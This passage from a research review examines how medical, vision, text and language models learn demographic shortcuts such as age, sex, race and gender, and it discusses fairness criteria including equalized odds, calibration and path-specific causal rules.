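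The evidence for race is weaker. The dataset for this experiment had only 85 Black participants, so the researchers could not make the skew as strong, and performance fell less. One of the two networks did much worse on Black people with Alzheimer's disease. Achara and colleagues suggest that it may simply have been trained on too few of them to learn what the disease looks like.

They also looked for the shortcut in the brain regions that influenced each prediction. Regions that mattered more to the skewed disease model than to the unskewed one often mattered for recognising sex too. The rank correlation between the two sets of differences was 0.59 to 0.85 for sex, where 1 means the same order. For race, it was 0.32 in one network and close to zero in the other. However, both sets of differences are measured from the same baseline, which can itself create a correlation. A test that allowed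 for this was significant in only three of the six comparisons, so the drop in performance is better evidence of the shortcut than the brain regions are.

### Heart attacks and pretraining on age and sex

Learning about age and sex can help a model without giving it a shortcut. In *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms*, Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues (2025) used recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECGs) to predict whether emergency patients with chest pain would be diagnosed with a heart attack within 30 days. Their data covered 44,370 such visits to Swedish hospitals, about 6% of which led to that diagnosis.

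They also had about 837,000 ECGs from other patients, labeled with each patient's age and sex but not for heart attacks. They pretrained networks to predict age, sex or both from these recordings, then trained them on the chest pain data. For the best network, pretraining on age raised the AUROC for heart attacks from 0.793 to 0.852.

This improvement could have come from a shortcut. In the chest pain data, heart attacks affected 0.6% of patients under 46 and 9.7% of those over 74, and they were nearly twice as common in men as in women. Pretraining might only have taught the networks to detect age and sex, which a hospital already has on record.

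To test this, the researchers gave a second, simpler model the recorded age and sex along with each network's prediction, for networks with and without pretraining. If pretraining had helped only by revealing age and sex, supplying both directly should have removed its advantage.

| Network | ECG only, no pretraining | ECG only, pretrained on age | Age and sex added, no pretraining | Age and sex added, pretrained on age |
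|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small baseline | 0.768 | 0.789 | 0.784 | 0.795 |
| 0.9 million parameters | 0.793 | 0.852 | 0.814 | 0.850 |
| 7 million parameters | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.806 | 0.841 |
| 33 million parameters | 0.723 | 0.788 | 0.758 | 0.800 |

The table gives the AUROC for heart attacks. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining still helped every network after the researchers added age and sex. In the best network, the gain from pretraining shrank from 0.059 to 0.036, about 60% of its original size. Age and sex can explain part of the improvement, but pretraining seems to have taught the networks something else about reading ECGs.

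Results within groups support this. Pretraining improved the AUROC among men and among women, and a patient's sex cannot help to rank patients of the same sex. It also improved the AUROC in all four age bands, except that one network pretrained on sex did slightly worse on patients over 74. The gains were generally larger for women and younger patients.

Nyström and colleagues conclude that age and sex "do not appear to be shortcuts". Their test supports that conclusion about the gain from pretraining, but it doesn't show that the finished model ignores age and sex. Adding them raised the best network's AUROC by 0.021 without pretraining and left it almost unchanged with pretraining. The pretrained network's predictions probably already reflected much of the information in age and sex, so its performance might still fall where age and sex are linked differently to heart attacks. In addition,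 the simpler model was a logistic regression, which may not capture the full relationship between age and risk.

### Drug use in clinical notes

Language models can learn shortcuts from text. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, gave models the social history sections of hospital notes and asked them to classify each patient's drug use as current, past or none. A false positive records drug use that the note does not support, which could expose the patient to stigma.

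Given instructions but no examples, Meta's Llama-70B had a false positive rate of 66% on notes that recorded alcohol use and 29% on other notes. The rates for smoking were similar, at 61% and 30%. To test whether the model relied on these cues, the researchers deleted the mentions of alcohol. The false positive rate on the notes that had recorded alcohol use fell from 66% to 55%.

That deletion shows that the model used a shortcut, because changing the cue changed the predictions. But it removed only 11 points of the 37-point difference. Other features of the notes, such as mentions of smoking, may account for the rest. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced the rate to 34%, so the model could often avoid the error when prompted differently.

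The researchers also compared errors by gender. Among notes that recorded alcohol use, Llama-70B's false positive rate was 71% for men and 54% for women. They describe this as another spurious correlation, in which models "inappropriately leverage patient gender". But they did not remove or swap the words that reveal gender to test whether the model relied on them. Notes about men may differ in other ways that affect the model.

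The disparity is also uncertain. The published percentages correspond to 74 of 104 notes about men and 22 of 41 notes about women, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 35 points for the difference. Among notes that did not record alcohol use, the two rates were almost equal. On notes that recorded it, Alibaba's Qwen-72B had a higher false positive rate for women (68%) than for men (61%). Sakib and colleagues therefore have good evidence that alcohol is a shortcut in this task, but not that gender is one.

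### Agents that read chest X-rays

Some newer systems are agents, which are language models that answer questions by calling other programs. In *DUCX*, Xu, Jin and Li (2026) studied an agent for chest X-rays that can call tools such as a disease classifier, a report writer and a program that outlines organs. They ran it with five language models on 4,500 multiple-choice questions from two collections, and compared results by gender and between patients under 60 and older patients.

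Unfairness could enter such a system if a tool works less well for one group, or if the language model chooses different tools or words its answers differently for different patients. Xu and colleagues measured all three. When the agent used the organ-outlining tool, for example, accuracy differed between groups by up to 50 percentage points. The agent's sequence of tools also differed by gender, and for one language model the number of cautious words such as "may" and "possibly" differed greatly between groups.

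Differences in the final answers were generally smaller. The language model Qwen3-VL had an accuracy of 67% on one collection, with a difference of about 2 points between the age groups. The largest gap in equalized odds was 20.8 points (confidence interval 8.9 to 33.7). Each question had its own six possible answers, so this gap does not correspond to missed disease or false alarms as it would for a diagnostic classifier. The reported gaps are also absolute values, so chance alone produces values above zero.

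None of these comparisons tests for a shortcut, because the researchers did not vary age or gender on its own. Each group's questions came from different patients, and one group may have had harder cases or diseases that call for different tools.

### Detecting Parkinson's disease by phone

The mPower study of Parkinson's disease recruited volunteers who used their own phones to record themselves walking, speaking and tapping the screen. In *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018) used 30-second recordings from the phones' motion sensors to distinguish people with Parkinson's disease from those without it. Parkinson's disease affects how people walk, but so do age and gender, which were linked to the diagnosis in the data as collected.

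The volunteers without the disease were usually younger than those with it. This link between age and diagnosis comes partly from recruitment. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning* (2018) explains that younger people tend to be more comfortable with technology and more likely to join such a study. Parkinson's disease is more common in men, but women made up a larger share of the volunteers with the disease than of those without it.

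The researchers trained two kinds of model, and both had an AUROC above 0.81. To find out how much of this performance could come from age and gender, they divided the volunteers into six groups by gender and three age bands, then randomly shuffled the diagnoses within each group. Each group kept the same share of people with the disease, but a person's diagnosis was now related to their walking only through age and gender. Models trained and tested on the shuffled data still had an average AUROC of about 0.7.

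Chaibub Neto and colleagues then estimated the AUROC that each original model would have without this advantage:

0.5 + (observed AUROC − m) × (s₀ / s)

In this formula, m and s are the average and standard deviation of the AUROC over many shuffles within groups, and s₀ is its standard deviation when the researchers shuffle diagnoses across everyone. The ratio expresses the improvement over the shuffled models relative to ordinary chance variation. The estimate was about 0.66, so the models detected the disease much worse than their scores suggested.

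Models trained on shuffled diagnoses have nothing to learn except age and gender, so they may use these attributes more than the original models did. But the researchers also ran the analysis on a subset of volunteers matched for age and gender. In this subset, models trained on shuffled diagnoses did no better than chance, and the ordinary AUROC agreed closely with the corrected one. The link between diagnosis and these attributes in the full data had therefore inflated the scores. The method can still miss part of the effect if the age bands are too wide. It detected much less influence of age with two bands than with four.

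Similar imbalances appear in later work. *Dynamic Assessment of Fine Motor Control and Vocalization in Parkinson Disease*, a 2025 study of tapping and speech, reports that its patients and healthy volunteers were not adequately matched for age and sex. *Longitudinal voice biomarker trajectory modelling for Parkinson's disease severity*, a 2026 study of mPower voice recordings, cites a finding by Straczkiewicz and colleagues that failing to account for age, sex and other illnesses can substantially distort results from this dataset.

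### Induced shortcuts and data as collected

When researchers create the link between an attribute and a disease, they know how their training sets differ and can attribute a drop in performance to that difference with some confidence. But the size of the drop depends on how strong they make the link. Jabbour and colleagues imposed a correlation of 1 in their experiments. They also measured the existing correlations in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and across 14 labels the strongest was 0.24 with age and 0.07 with sex. Readers therefore can't infer from the fall from 0.78 to 0.53 after they linked sex to pneumonia how a model trained on the whole of MIMIC-CXR would perform.

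The skin lesion experiment came closer to natural conditions. Among the archive's sources, the odds ratio between female sex and melanoma ranged from 0.475 to 1.185, so the association does reverse between real collections. That is about a 2.5-fold difference, whereas the experiment changed the ratio fourfold, from 0.5 to 2, and lowered the AUROC by 6%. This suggests that the change in the sex association alone would usually lower the AUROC by less when a model moves between these sources. Even so, a small change in the AUROC can hide a large change in errors for one group, as in the worked example.

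Diagnosis is sometimes strongly linked to age or sex in data as collected, as in the mPower study and the COVID-19 collections that combined adult patients with children from another source. Large hospital collections where everyone was scanned as part of their care seem to have weaker links with age and much weaker ones with sex.

The mPower result is the best evidence among these cases that a demographic shortcut can arise without anyone deliberately skewing the data. The alcohol shortcut also arose this way, but it does not involve a sensitive attribute such as age or gender. The experiments on heart failure, artery disease, melanoma and Alzheimer's disease show that models will use sex when it predicts the diagnosis strongly enough in the training data. They do not show how much models trained on ordinary hospital data rely on it.

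## Cases outside medicine

Models that classify photographs, biographies or job applications can use gender as a shortcut too. Reliance on gender is easier to test in text than in scans, because a researcher can replace "she" with "he" without changing the rest of a biography.

### Hair colour in celebrity photographs

CelebA is a public collection of celebrity photographs with labels for gender, hair colour and other features. Researchers often use it to study shortcuts by training a network to decide whether the person in a photograph is blond. *ExMap* (2024) gives the number of images in each group:

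| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| Women, blond | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| Men, blond | 1,387 | 180 |

In the training images, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. Gender helps a network classify hair color even though the hair is visible, because some hair could pass for either dark blond or light brown. In those cases, guessing "blond" for women and "not blond" for men lowers the average error.

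*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reported that a network with standard training classified 94.8% of the test images correctly, but only 41.1% of the images of blond men, its worst group. It misclassified about 106 of the 180 blond men, too few to affect the overall score much. The same network was at least 99.9% accurate on every group in the training images, so it had apparently memorised many of the blond men without learning to recognise others.

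Standard training still gives similar results, but newer methods do much better. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy on the worst group of 47.7% with standard training, 89.3% with group DRO, the group-robust training method that Sagawa and colleagues had studied, and 91.0%, the highest figure, with a method called PDE. Group DRO and PDE both need gender labels for every training image. Jo and colleagues' own method needs them only for a smaller validation set, and it reached 90.4%. Each blond man in the test set accounts for 0.56 percentage points, so the 0.6-point gap between this method and PDE is equivalent to about one photograph.

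Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.7% without gender labels, compared with 44.6% for standard training. Average accuracy fell from 95.5% to 90.1%. On the CelebA test set, their method would classify at least 74 more blond men correctly but make about 1,100 more errors overall. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, warn that tests on large datasets can make correction methods look more robust than they are, because developers have many examples from the rare group to tune on. Medical datasets are often much smaller.

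Low accuracy on blond men does not prove that the network uses gender. *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) points out that other features are also correlated with hair colour in CelebA. About 46% of the blond people and 29% of the others have wavy hair. Almost no blond people are bald or wear a hat, compared with more than 8% of the others. Short hair also seems to be less common among blond people, although the researchers judged this only by looking at the images.

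*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) provides more direct evidence. The researchers altered photographs to change a hair classifier's score, then checked how the alterations affected a separate classifier for "male". With standard training, the two scores tended to move in opposite directions. With group DRO, the relationship was slightly positive. The hair classifier with standard training therefore responded to features that also indicate gender, though these could include hair length.

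*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares the regions of a photograph that matter to hair-colour classifiers with those that matter to gender classifiers. The same group had made a similar comparison between disease and sex classifiers on brain scans. The correlations varied with how strongly the training data linked hair colour to gender. The experiments are evidence that hair-colour classifiers rely on gender or on features closely tied to it, but they do not fully separate the two.

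### Predicting occupations from biographies

Recruiters sometimes need to work out a person's occupation from an online biography. For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed the first sentence of each, which stated the occupation, and trained three kinds of model to predict the occupation from the rest. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns.

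The simplest model, which only registered which words were present, recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set, so their share of the surgeons whom the model recognised was

(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 0.116

A recruiter who contacted only these people would reach a group that was 11.6% women. Across occupations, the models tended to be worse at recognising women where there were fewer of them, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.86. In a simulation where each round's correctly recognised people became the next round's candidates, the minority gender's share kept shrinking.

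These differences alone do not establish that the models rely on gender, because male and female surgeons may describe different work. To test for reliance, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies and swapped the other gender words, such as "he" and "she". The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the simplest model, 4.6% with a neural network and 12.2% with a model that averaged numerical representations of the words. After the swap, the simplest model correctly classified as surgeons some women it had previously classified as physicians or professors. These changes are experimental evidence that the models relied on gender, although removing the names may account for some of them.

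### What remains after deleting gender

One remedy is to delete gender words before training. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and the titles "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms", then retrained the models. Overall accuracy stayed about the same and the gaps between men and women shrank, but some remained large. The correlation between these gaps and the share of women in each occupation was still 0.71 to 0.74.

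The remaining text still contained information about gender. To measure it, the researchers selected equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so that knowing the occupation would not help to guess the gender. A simple classifier guessed gender correctly from the remaining words 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The words that contributed most to the network's predictions were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". Such words are proxies, information that can stand in for a deleted attribute. Many other words are slightly more common in one gender's biographies, and the researchers concluded that deleting them all would not be feasible.

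They also examined how much weight the occupation network gave each word. After the deletions, the network gave more weight to "women" in every occupation, which suggests that it was using the word as a substitute for the missing pronouns. This is weaker evidence than the swapping experiment, because the word may describe someone's work, as it does for a doctor who specialises in women's health, and because the network also gave it weight in occupations with little or no gap.

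Deleting gender words only from the training data can make a model rely on them more. When the researchers gave biographies with pronouns to the network trained without them, it put more weight on "she" than the network trained with them did. Its numerical representations of words came from a large body of other text, so it could respond to "she" without having seen it in a training biography. Developers who delete such words from the training data therefore also need to delete them from the text the model receives in use.

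### Language models as recruiters

Employers can now use a general-purpose language model to assess résumés without training a model on their own hiring records. Researchers test such systems by submitting matched applications that differ only in signs of identity, a method borrowed from studies of human recruiters.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 13 language models for gender bias in hiring. Each model was asked to act as a hiring manager and decide whether to invite an applicant to a phone interview. The test used 48,048 pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history and age, but one had a man's name and the other a woman's.

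GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited men 1.92 percentage points more often than women. Ten of the other twelve models, all from 2024 or later, favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant difference. The researchers suggest that developers' later training methods first reversed the older bias and then reduced it. They did not test this explanation, and the evidence for the older bias comes from a single model.

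A small average difference can also hide larger effects on individuals. GPT-3.5-turbo invited only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827, so changing the name changed the decision in 5.4% of pairs, almost three times the net difference. Some of these changes may reflect the particular names rather than gender.

Even with names removed, résumés can differ by gender in how they describe people. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, keeping work history, education and skills the same. They varied names, titles, pronouns and stereotypically gendered wording, such as "decisive" and "technical lead" for men and "empathetic" and "people manager" for women. Five language models estimated a salary for every version, both in the role of an ordinary recruiter and in that of a senior expert. The average estimate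 was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

The researchers then separated the effects of the two kinds of cue, using 300 résumés and four of the models. With identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models in the ordinary recruiter's role, but in only one model in the senior expert's role. Male-coded wording raised it in all eight combinations of model and role. Where the effect of name, title and pronouns was clear, it accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

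This experiment shows that gender-coded wording can affect an estimate even when names and pronouns do not differ, but not that the models treated the wording as a sign of gender. A "technical lead" may sound better paid than a "people manager", whoever holds the job. The wording could still disadvantage women if people describe them differently, as earlier research cited by Keita and colleagues found in letters of recommendation. The size of the effect in real applications is uncertain, because a language model generated most of the wording and the researchers did not check it with human readers.

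The two studies appear to disagree about which gender the models favour. Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1 invited women more often in Gao and colleagues' test, while the Llama and DeepSeek models in the other study, which may have been different versions, gave men higher salary estimates. But the studies used different cues and asked for different decisions, and a test of one hiring decision is weak evidence about another. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Sorokovikova and colleagues in which bias was negligible in answers to benchmark questions and strongest in advice on salary negotiation. They also cite Karvonen and Marks, who found in 2025 that adding realistic context to a hiring task produced differences of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates.

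There is less evidence on age. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten language models to rate statements such as "Organizations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older workers" and the reverse. Nine leaned towards older workers, in most cases only slightly. Ratings of general statements may not predict how a model treats an applicant whose graduation date or long work history reveals their age.

### Allegations against Workday

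The best-known legal case is Mobley v. Workday, a proposed class action against a company that sells software for screening job applicants. Derek Mobley, who is over 40, African American and disabled, filed it in 2023. According to The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules*, he alleges that he was turned down for scores of jobs he applied for through Workday's platform.

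In June 2026, a federal judge let plaintiffs proceed with claims that the software disadvantaged women, Black applicants and people over 40. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that the judge also allowed a claim about "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment. Such gaps could also reveal gender, since women more often interrupt paid work to care for children, but the reported claim concerns disability. Workday denies the allegations, and the ruling does not establish that the software relied on any of these attributes, directly or through proxies.

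### Past decisions as labels

Unlike a doctor assessing the risk of disease, an employer rarely has good reason to consider gender, so developers who reduce a hiring model's reliance on gender have less legitimate use of it to preserve. They still have to decide which differences between résumés reflect qualifications and which only reveal gender.

The labels are often a bigger problem. CelebA's labels describe something visible, and those in *Bias in Bios* come from occupations stated in the biographies. But a company that trains a model to select applicants may have only its past hiring decisions as labels, and these can contain the recruiters' bias. In a review of experiments with human recruiters, cited by Keita and colleagues, Lippens and colleagues found that discrimination against older applicants was at least as severe as discrimination against ethnic minorities.

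Suppose a company's recruiters invited 30% of qualified men to interview but only 20% of equally qualified women. A model trained on these decisions would minimise its error by scoring the men 0.3 and the women 0.2. It would be calibrated within each group and would do well on held-out data, whose labels contain the same bias (an annotation disparity). It might also do well at another company whose recruiters shared the bias, so the drop in performance that exposed shortcuts in the medical experiments might never appear.

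Labels are harder to check in hiring than in medicine, where researchers can sometimes ask experts to check them, as they did with the chest X-ray reports. Nobody knows how most rejected applicants would have done in the job. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, note the lack of large résumé collections with known correct rankings. Even without a correct ranking, swapping the names on résumés can show that a model treats equally qualified applicants differently, but it can't show whether either applicant's score is right.

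## Deciding which uses of age and sex are acceptable

Some uses of age and sex in medicine are sound, so developers of a medical model need to decide which uses they will accept. They should decide before testing the model, because the same result can be a fault by one standard and good practice by another.

Glaucoma, an eye disease, illustrates the difficulty because it becomes much more common with age, and both the disease and ageing change the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) studied three pretrained image models on PAPILA, a collection of retinal photographs in which the healthy people are younger than the glaucoma patients. Removing information about age and sex from the models' features lowered the AUROC for glaucoma by 0.03 to 0.09. When Sharma matched 79 eyes with glaucoma to healthy eyes from people of similar age, removing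 this information no longer detectably lowered the AUROC.

The models therefore probably benefited from the age difference between patients and healthy people. The alternative explanation is that disease and age change the image in similar ways, so removing age also removes evidence of disease. Such an overlap should have remained after matching, although 79 pairs may be too few to detect a small one.

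Sharma calls this use of age a shortcut because the study's definition covers any gain from the link between age and diagnosis. It might not be a shortcut under Brown and colleagues' definition, which exempts reliance that considerably improves performance, because an improvement of 0.09 could qualify.

The link between sex and breast cancer raises different problems, and so does race. Race can predict a diagnosis because groups differ in their access to care, and people who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses.

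### Allowing no reliance

The main argument for allowing no reliance on sensitive attributes is that patients with the same signs of disease should get the same prediction. This protects atypical patients, such as a man with breast cancer or a young person with glaucoma. The argument is strongest where race stands in for access to care. Brown and colleagues treat race as a social construct and suggest that any use of such an attribute is likely to be a shortcut. However, ignoring race does not correct the labels. If doctors often miss a disease in people with poor access to care, a model can still learn from other data, such as a short medical record, to score those people too low.

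A strict version of this rule would forbid the model from encoding the attribute at all. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, argue that this goes too far. If the features have the same distribution in men and women, so do the predictions. This condition is called demographic parity, and under it a breast cancer model would have to flag men as often as women. They cite a proof that, under demographic parity, the error rates of two groups add up to at least the difference in their disease rates. If 40% of older and 10% of younger patients had glaucoma, the two error rates would total at least 30%, however clear the images were.

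A milder version requires only that a prediction stay the same if the patient's sex changed and everything else stayed fixed. But it is unclear what should stay fixed. Petersen and colleagues point out that turning a woman's chest X-ray into a man's could mean changing the torso, the organs, the distribution of tissue and how the disease looks. A breast cancer model that ignores sex may also make errors because tissue density differs between men and women.

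### Allowing reliance that improves performance

Brown and colleagues' definition suggests a more permissive rule, under which a model may rely on age or sex if doing so clearly improves its performance. Patients benefit from accurate predictions, and ignoring a real risk factor can make predictions worse. Using sex to predict breast cancer would easily qualify. Using age to predict glaucoma might qualify on PAPILA, but the gain there depends on an unusually young healthy group and could disappear in a clinic.

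Under this rule, whether a use is acceptable depends heavily on the test data. If the labels reflect unequal access to care, using race can improve measured accuracy by helping the model predict who gets a diagnosis rather than who is ill. Breast cancer is also so rare in men that a model could miss most of their cases with almost no loss of overall accuracy.

Even so, the rule can exclude some uses of race. Brown and colleagues varied how strongly models for detecting an enlarged heart encoded race, and found that models that encoded it more strongly tended to make less fair predictions. Some of the models were fairer than the original without performing worse.

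### Allowing only some causal paths

An attribute can affect a prediction through several causal paths, and a team may accept some and reject others. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, express this choice by marking each path 1 if the team permits it and 0 if not. They borrow the idea from discrimination law, which may allow a practice that disadvantages a group if the practice serves a "business necessity".

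For breast cancer, a team could permit the paths from sex to disease and from sex to breast density, but forbid a path through doctors' referral habits. For glaucoma, it could permit the path from age to glaucoma to the optic disc, but forbid the path from age to recruitment into the study. It could also forbid the path in which race affects access to care, which in turn affects the recorded diagnosis.

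Marking every path 0 leads to demographic parity, while marking every path 1 leads to predictive parity, which for risk scores amounts to calibration by group. Other combinations lead to criteria between these two, so how the paths are marked largely determines the fairness measure.

With tabular data, a team can sometimes enforce its list by choosing the inputs. In an example from *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026), the causal method keeps a variable that carries a legitimate effect and drops the sensitive attribute, its proxy and an artefact of the environment. The information in an image is harder to separate. Petersen and colleagues knew of no work that had applied path-specific rules to medical images, and note that such methods typically need a correct causal diagram and measurements of every variable in it.

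### Matching the attribute's true effect

Permitting a path does not determine how much influence it should have. Plečko and Bareinboim propose that, along a permitted path, the attribute should affect the prediction exactly as much as it affects the real outcome. For example, being female would raise the predicted risk of breast cancer by as much as it raises the actual risk. This rule guards against both ignoring a risk factor and exaggerating it.

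Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, turned a similar idea into a training method. They estimate the attribute's causal effect on the label, then add a penalty to the usual loss:

[(f(x) − f(x′)) − estimated effect]²

Here x′ is the same case with only the attribute changed. The penalty is zero when that change alters the prediction by exactly the estimated effect. In tests on artificial sentences, handwritten digits and tweets, models trained with this method relied less on misleading attributes than models trained the standard way.

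The effect is hardest to estimate where the attribute and the label are most strongly linked. In the sentence and digit data, the misleading attribute had no effect on the label, but the estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.70 (out of a maximum of 1) at the strongest correlation tested, 99%. PAPILA would be a similarly poor source for estimating the effect of age on glaucoma. An estimate of the effect of race based on recorded diagnoses could include the effect of access to care, and a model that matched it would reproduce the inequality. Kumar and colleagues warn that their method may not work when the label causes the input, as when a disease causes signs on a scan.

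### Predicting a cause from its effects

Diagnosis from a scan is usually anti-causal prediction, in which a model infers a cause from its effects. The patient's sex also affects the scan:

disease → image ← sex

By contrast, predicting heart disease from blood pressure is causal prediction, because blood pressure contributes to the disease.

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, show that in the anti-causal setting, equalized odds keeps a model's average loss stable when the link between sex and disease changes. They use a strict form of equalized odds, in which ill men and ill women have the same distribution of risk scores, and so do healthy men and healthy women.

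Let L(a, y) be the average loss for patients of sex a with disease status y. The overall average loss is the sum, over ill and healthy patients, of

P(y) × [P(man | y) × L(man, y) + P(woman | y) × L(woman, y)]

Suppose a new hospital has the same overall disease rate, and disease and sex affect images in the same way as before, but a larger share of its ill patients are men. Only the weights P(man | y) and P(woman | y) change. Under equalized odds, L(man, y) equals L(woman, y), so changing the weights has no effect.

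The same reasoning applies to missed cases. If a model misses 20% of ill men and 60% of ill women, it will miss 24% of ill patients at a hospital where 90% of them are men, and 56% at a hospital where 90% of them are women. A model that misses 35% of ill men and 35% of ill women will miss 35% of ill patients at both hospitals.

Makar and D'Amour also prove that the best model with stable loss uses only the image features that the disease affects, and that this model satisfies equalized odds. It loses some accuracy on the training data if sex is informative there, as the age-blind model did in the old/young example. It does not satisfy demographic parity when disease rates differ, because the group with more disease gets higher scores on average.

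These results depend on the disease looking much the same in both groups. Makar and D'Amour consider this plausible for pneumonia in men and women, but not for heart conditions on the ECGs of children and adults. It is also doubtful for breast cancer. Makar and D'Amour further assume that neither the attribute nor the disease causes the other, which is false for age. Their argument about the weights would still hold, but a hospital with older patients would usually have more disease overall, and the stability result does not cover that change.

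They tested the theory on 21,232 chest X-ray studies from CheXpert, each showing either pneumonia or no abnormality. They left out many healthy women, so that 90% of the training patients with pneumonia were women and 90% of those without it were men. Then they made six test sets, varying this figure from 10% to 95%.

A network with standard training had the highest AUROC on data like its training data, but its performance fell quickly as the link between sex and pneumonia weakened or reversed. A network trained to ignore sex, using data reweighted so that sex and pneumonia were unrelated, did worse than the standard network on data like the original training data but better on the test sets that differed most from it. A network trained towards demographic parity learned to use sex in the opposite direction. Networks with smaller violations of equalized odds tended to have more stable loss,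 but smaller violations of demographic parity were not associated with more stable loss.

The experiment supports the theory for the kind of change the theory describes. All the test images came from the same collection, so the experiment does not show how well the networks would work with a new hospital's scanners or patients.

### Why equalized odds and calibration conflict

Equalized odds has a drawback when doctors act on the predicted risk. Suppose a model flags 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy patients in each of two groups of 100 people. Half of group A is ill, compared with a fifth of group B.

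| Group | Ill, flagged | Ill, not flagged | Healthy, flagged | Healthy, not flagged | Share of flagged patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| B | 16 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 50% |

The error rates are equal, but a flagged patient has an 80% chance of being ill in group A and a 50% chance in group B. If the model gives every flagged patient the same risk score, that score is wrong for at least one group. To raise that chance to 80% in group B while still catching 16 ill people, the model could flag only 4 healthy people. The false positive rate in group B would then fall from 20% to 5%, which breaks equalized odds.

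The general relationship is

odds of disease among flagged patients = odds of disease in the group × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

If a model's false-positive and false-negative rates are equal across groups but the disease rates differ, the odds that a flagged patient has the disease must also differ, unless the model makes no errors.

Petersen and colleagues point out that the conflict concerns risk scores, and that a team can equalise error rates in the final decisions without forcing the scores to match. For example, a separate cutoff for each group can equalise the true positive rate, but two patients with the same risk may then get different decisions. Calibration by group suits a model whose risk estimates doctors will weigh against the harms of treatment, as long as disease rates in each group stay stable. Equalized odds is more attractive when the link between the attribute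 and the disease is likely to change.

### What a gap between groups can show

Models often perform differently across groups. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that such a difference does not by itself show that a model is unfair. They consider ideal models, which predict as well as the available information allows, and assume accurate labels and representative data. Even these models generally perform differently across groups, because the groups differ in their health and in how disease appears. In the situations they analyse, ideal prediction guarantees equalized odds only if the groups differ solely in how common the disease is and the model does not use group membership.

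They recommend checking whether a known difference between groups explains the gap in performance. For example, a team can reweight the whole test population so that its disease rate matches one group's, then compare the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on that group. If the gap disappears, the difference in disease rates can explain it. But a badly fitted model can pass this check, and unrepresentative data can invalidate it.

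However, a gap in error rates still affects patients even when it can be explained. In the old/young example, a perfectly calibrated model detected none of the ill young patients, and knowing that the disease is rarer in the young would not help them. Petersen and colleagues accept that equal error rates may be a desirable aim. Brown and colleagues judged that differences of 11% to 22% per decade of age in their original chest X-ray models would probably be unacceptable to users, absent other considerations.

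The two arguments are compatible, because a model can be as good as its data allow and still perform badly for one group. A performance gap between groups is a reason to look for the cause, which determines the remedy. If disease is harder to see in one group, those patients may need a different examination, but if the model relies on a shortcut, the model needs to change.

### Path-specific fairness in health records

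In *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data*, Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026) applied path-specific fairness to models that predict disease from health records. Their method requires a team to sort the data into four parts: the sensitive attribute, the outcome, the clinical record, and background factors. The background factors include other demographic data, earlier illnesses where known, and how often a person uses healthcare, which is a rough measure of access and trust.

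The researchers then estimate three effects. The direct effect is the part of the attribute's influence that does not pass through the clinical record. The indirect effect passes through the record, and the spurious effect comes from background factors associated with the attribute. Separating these effects requires assuming that the data include every important common cause.

They studied four diseases, using records from a large hospital system and from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The table gives the direct effects in percentage points. A positive number means men or Black patients were more likely to receive the diagnosis or the model's flag.

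| Disease | Comparison | Direct effect on recorded diagnoses | Direct effect on model's flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Men and women | 0.3 | 7.3 |
| Lupus | Men and women | −0.2 | −3.8 |
| Type 2 diabetes | Black and White patients | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Schizophrenia | Black and White patients | 1.8 | 12.0 |

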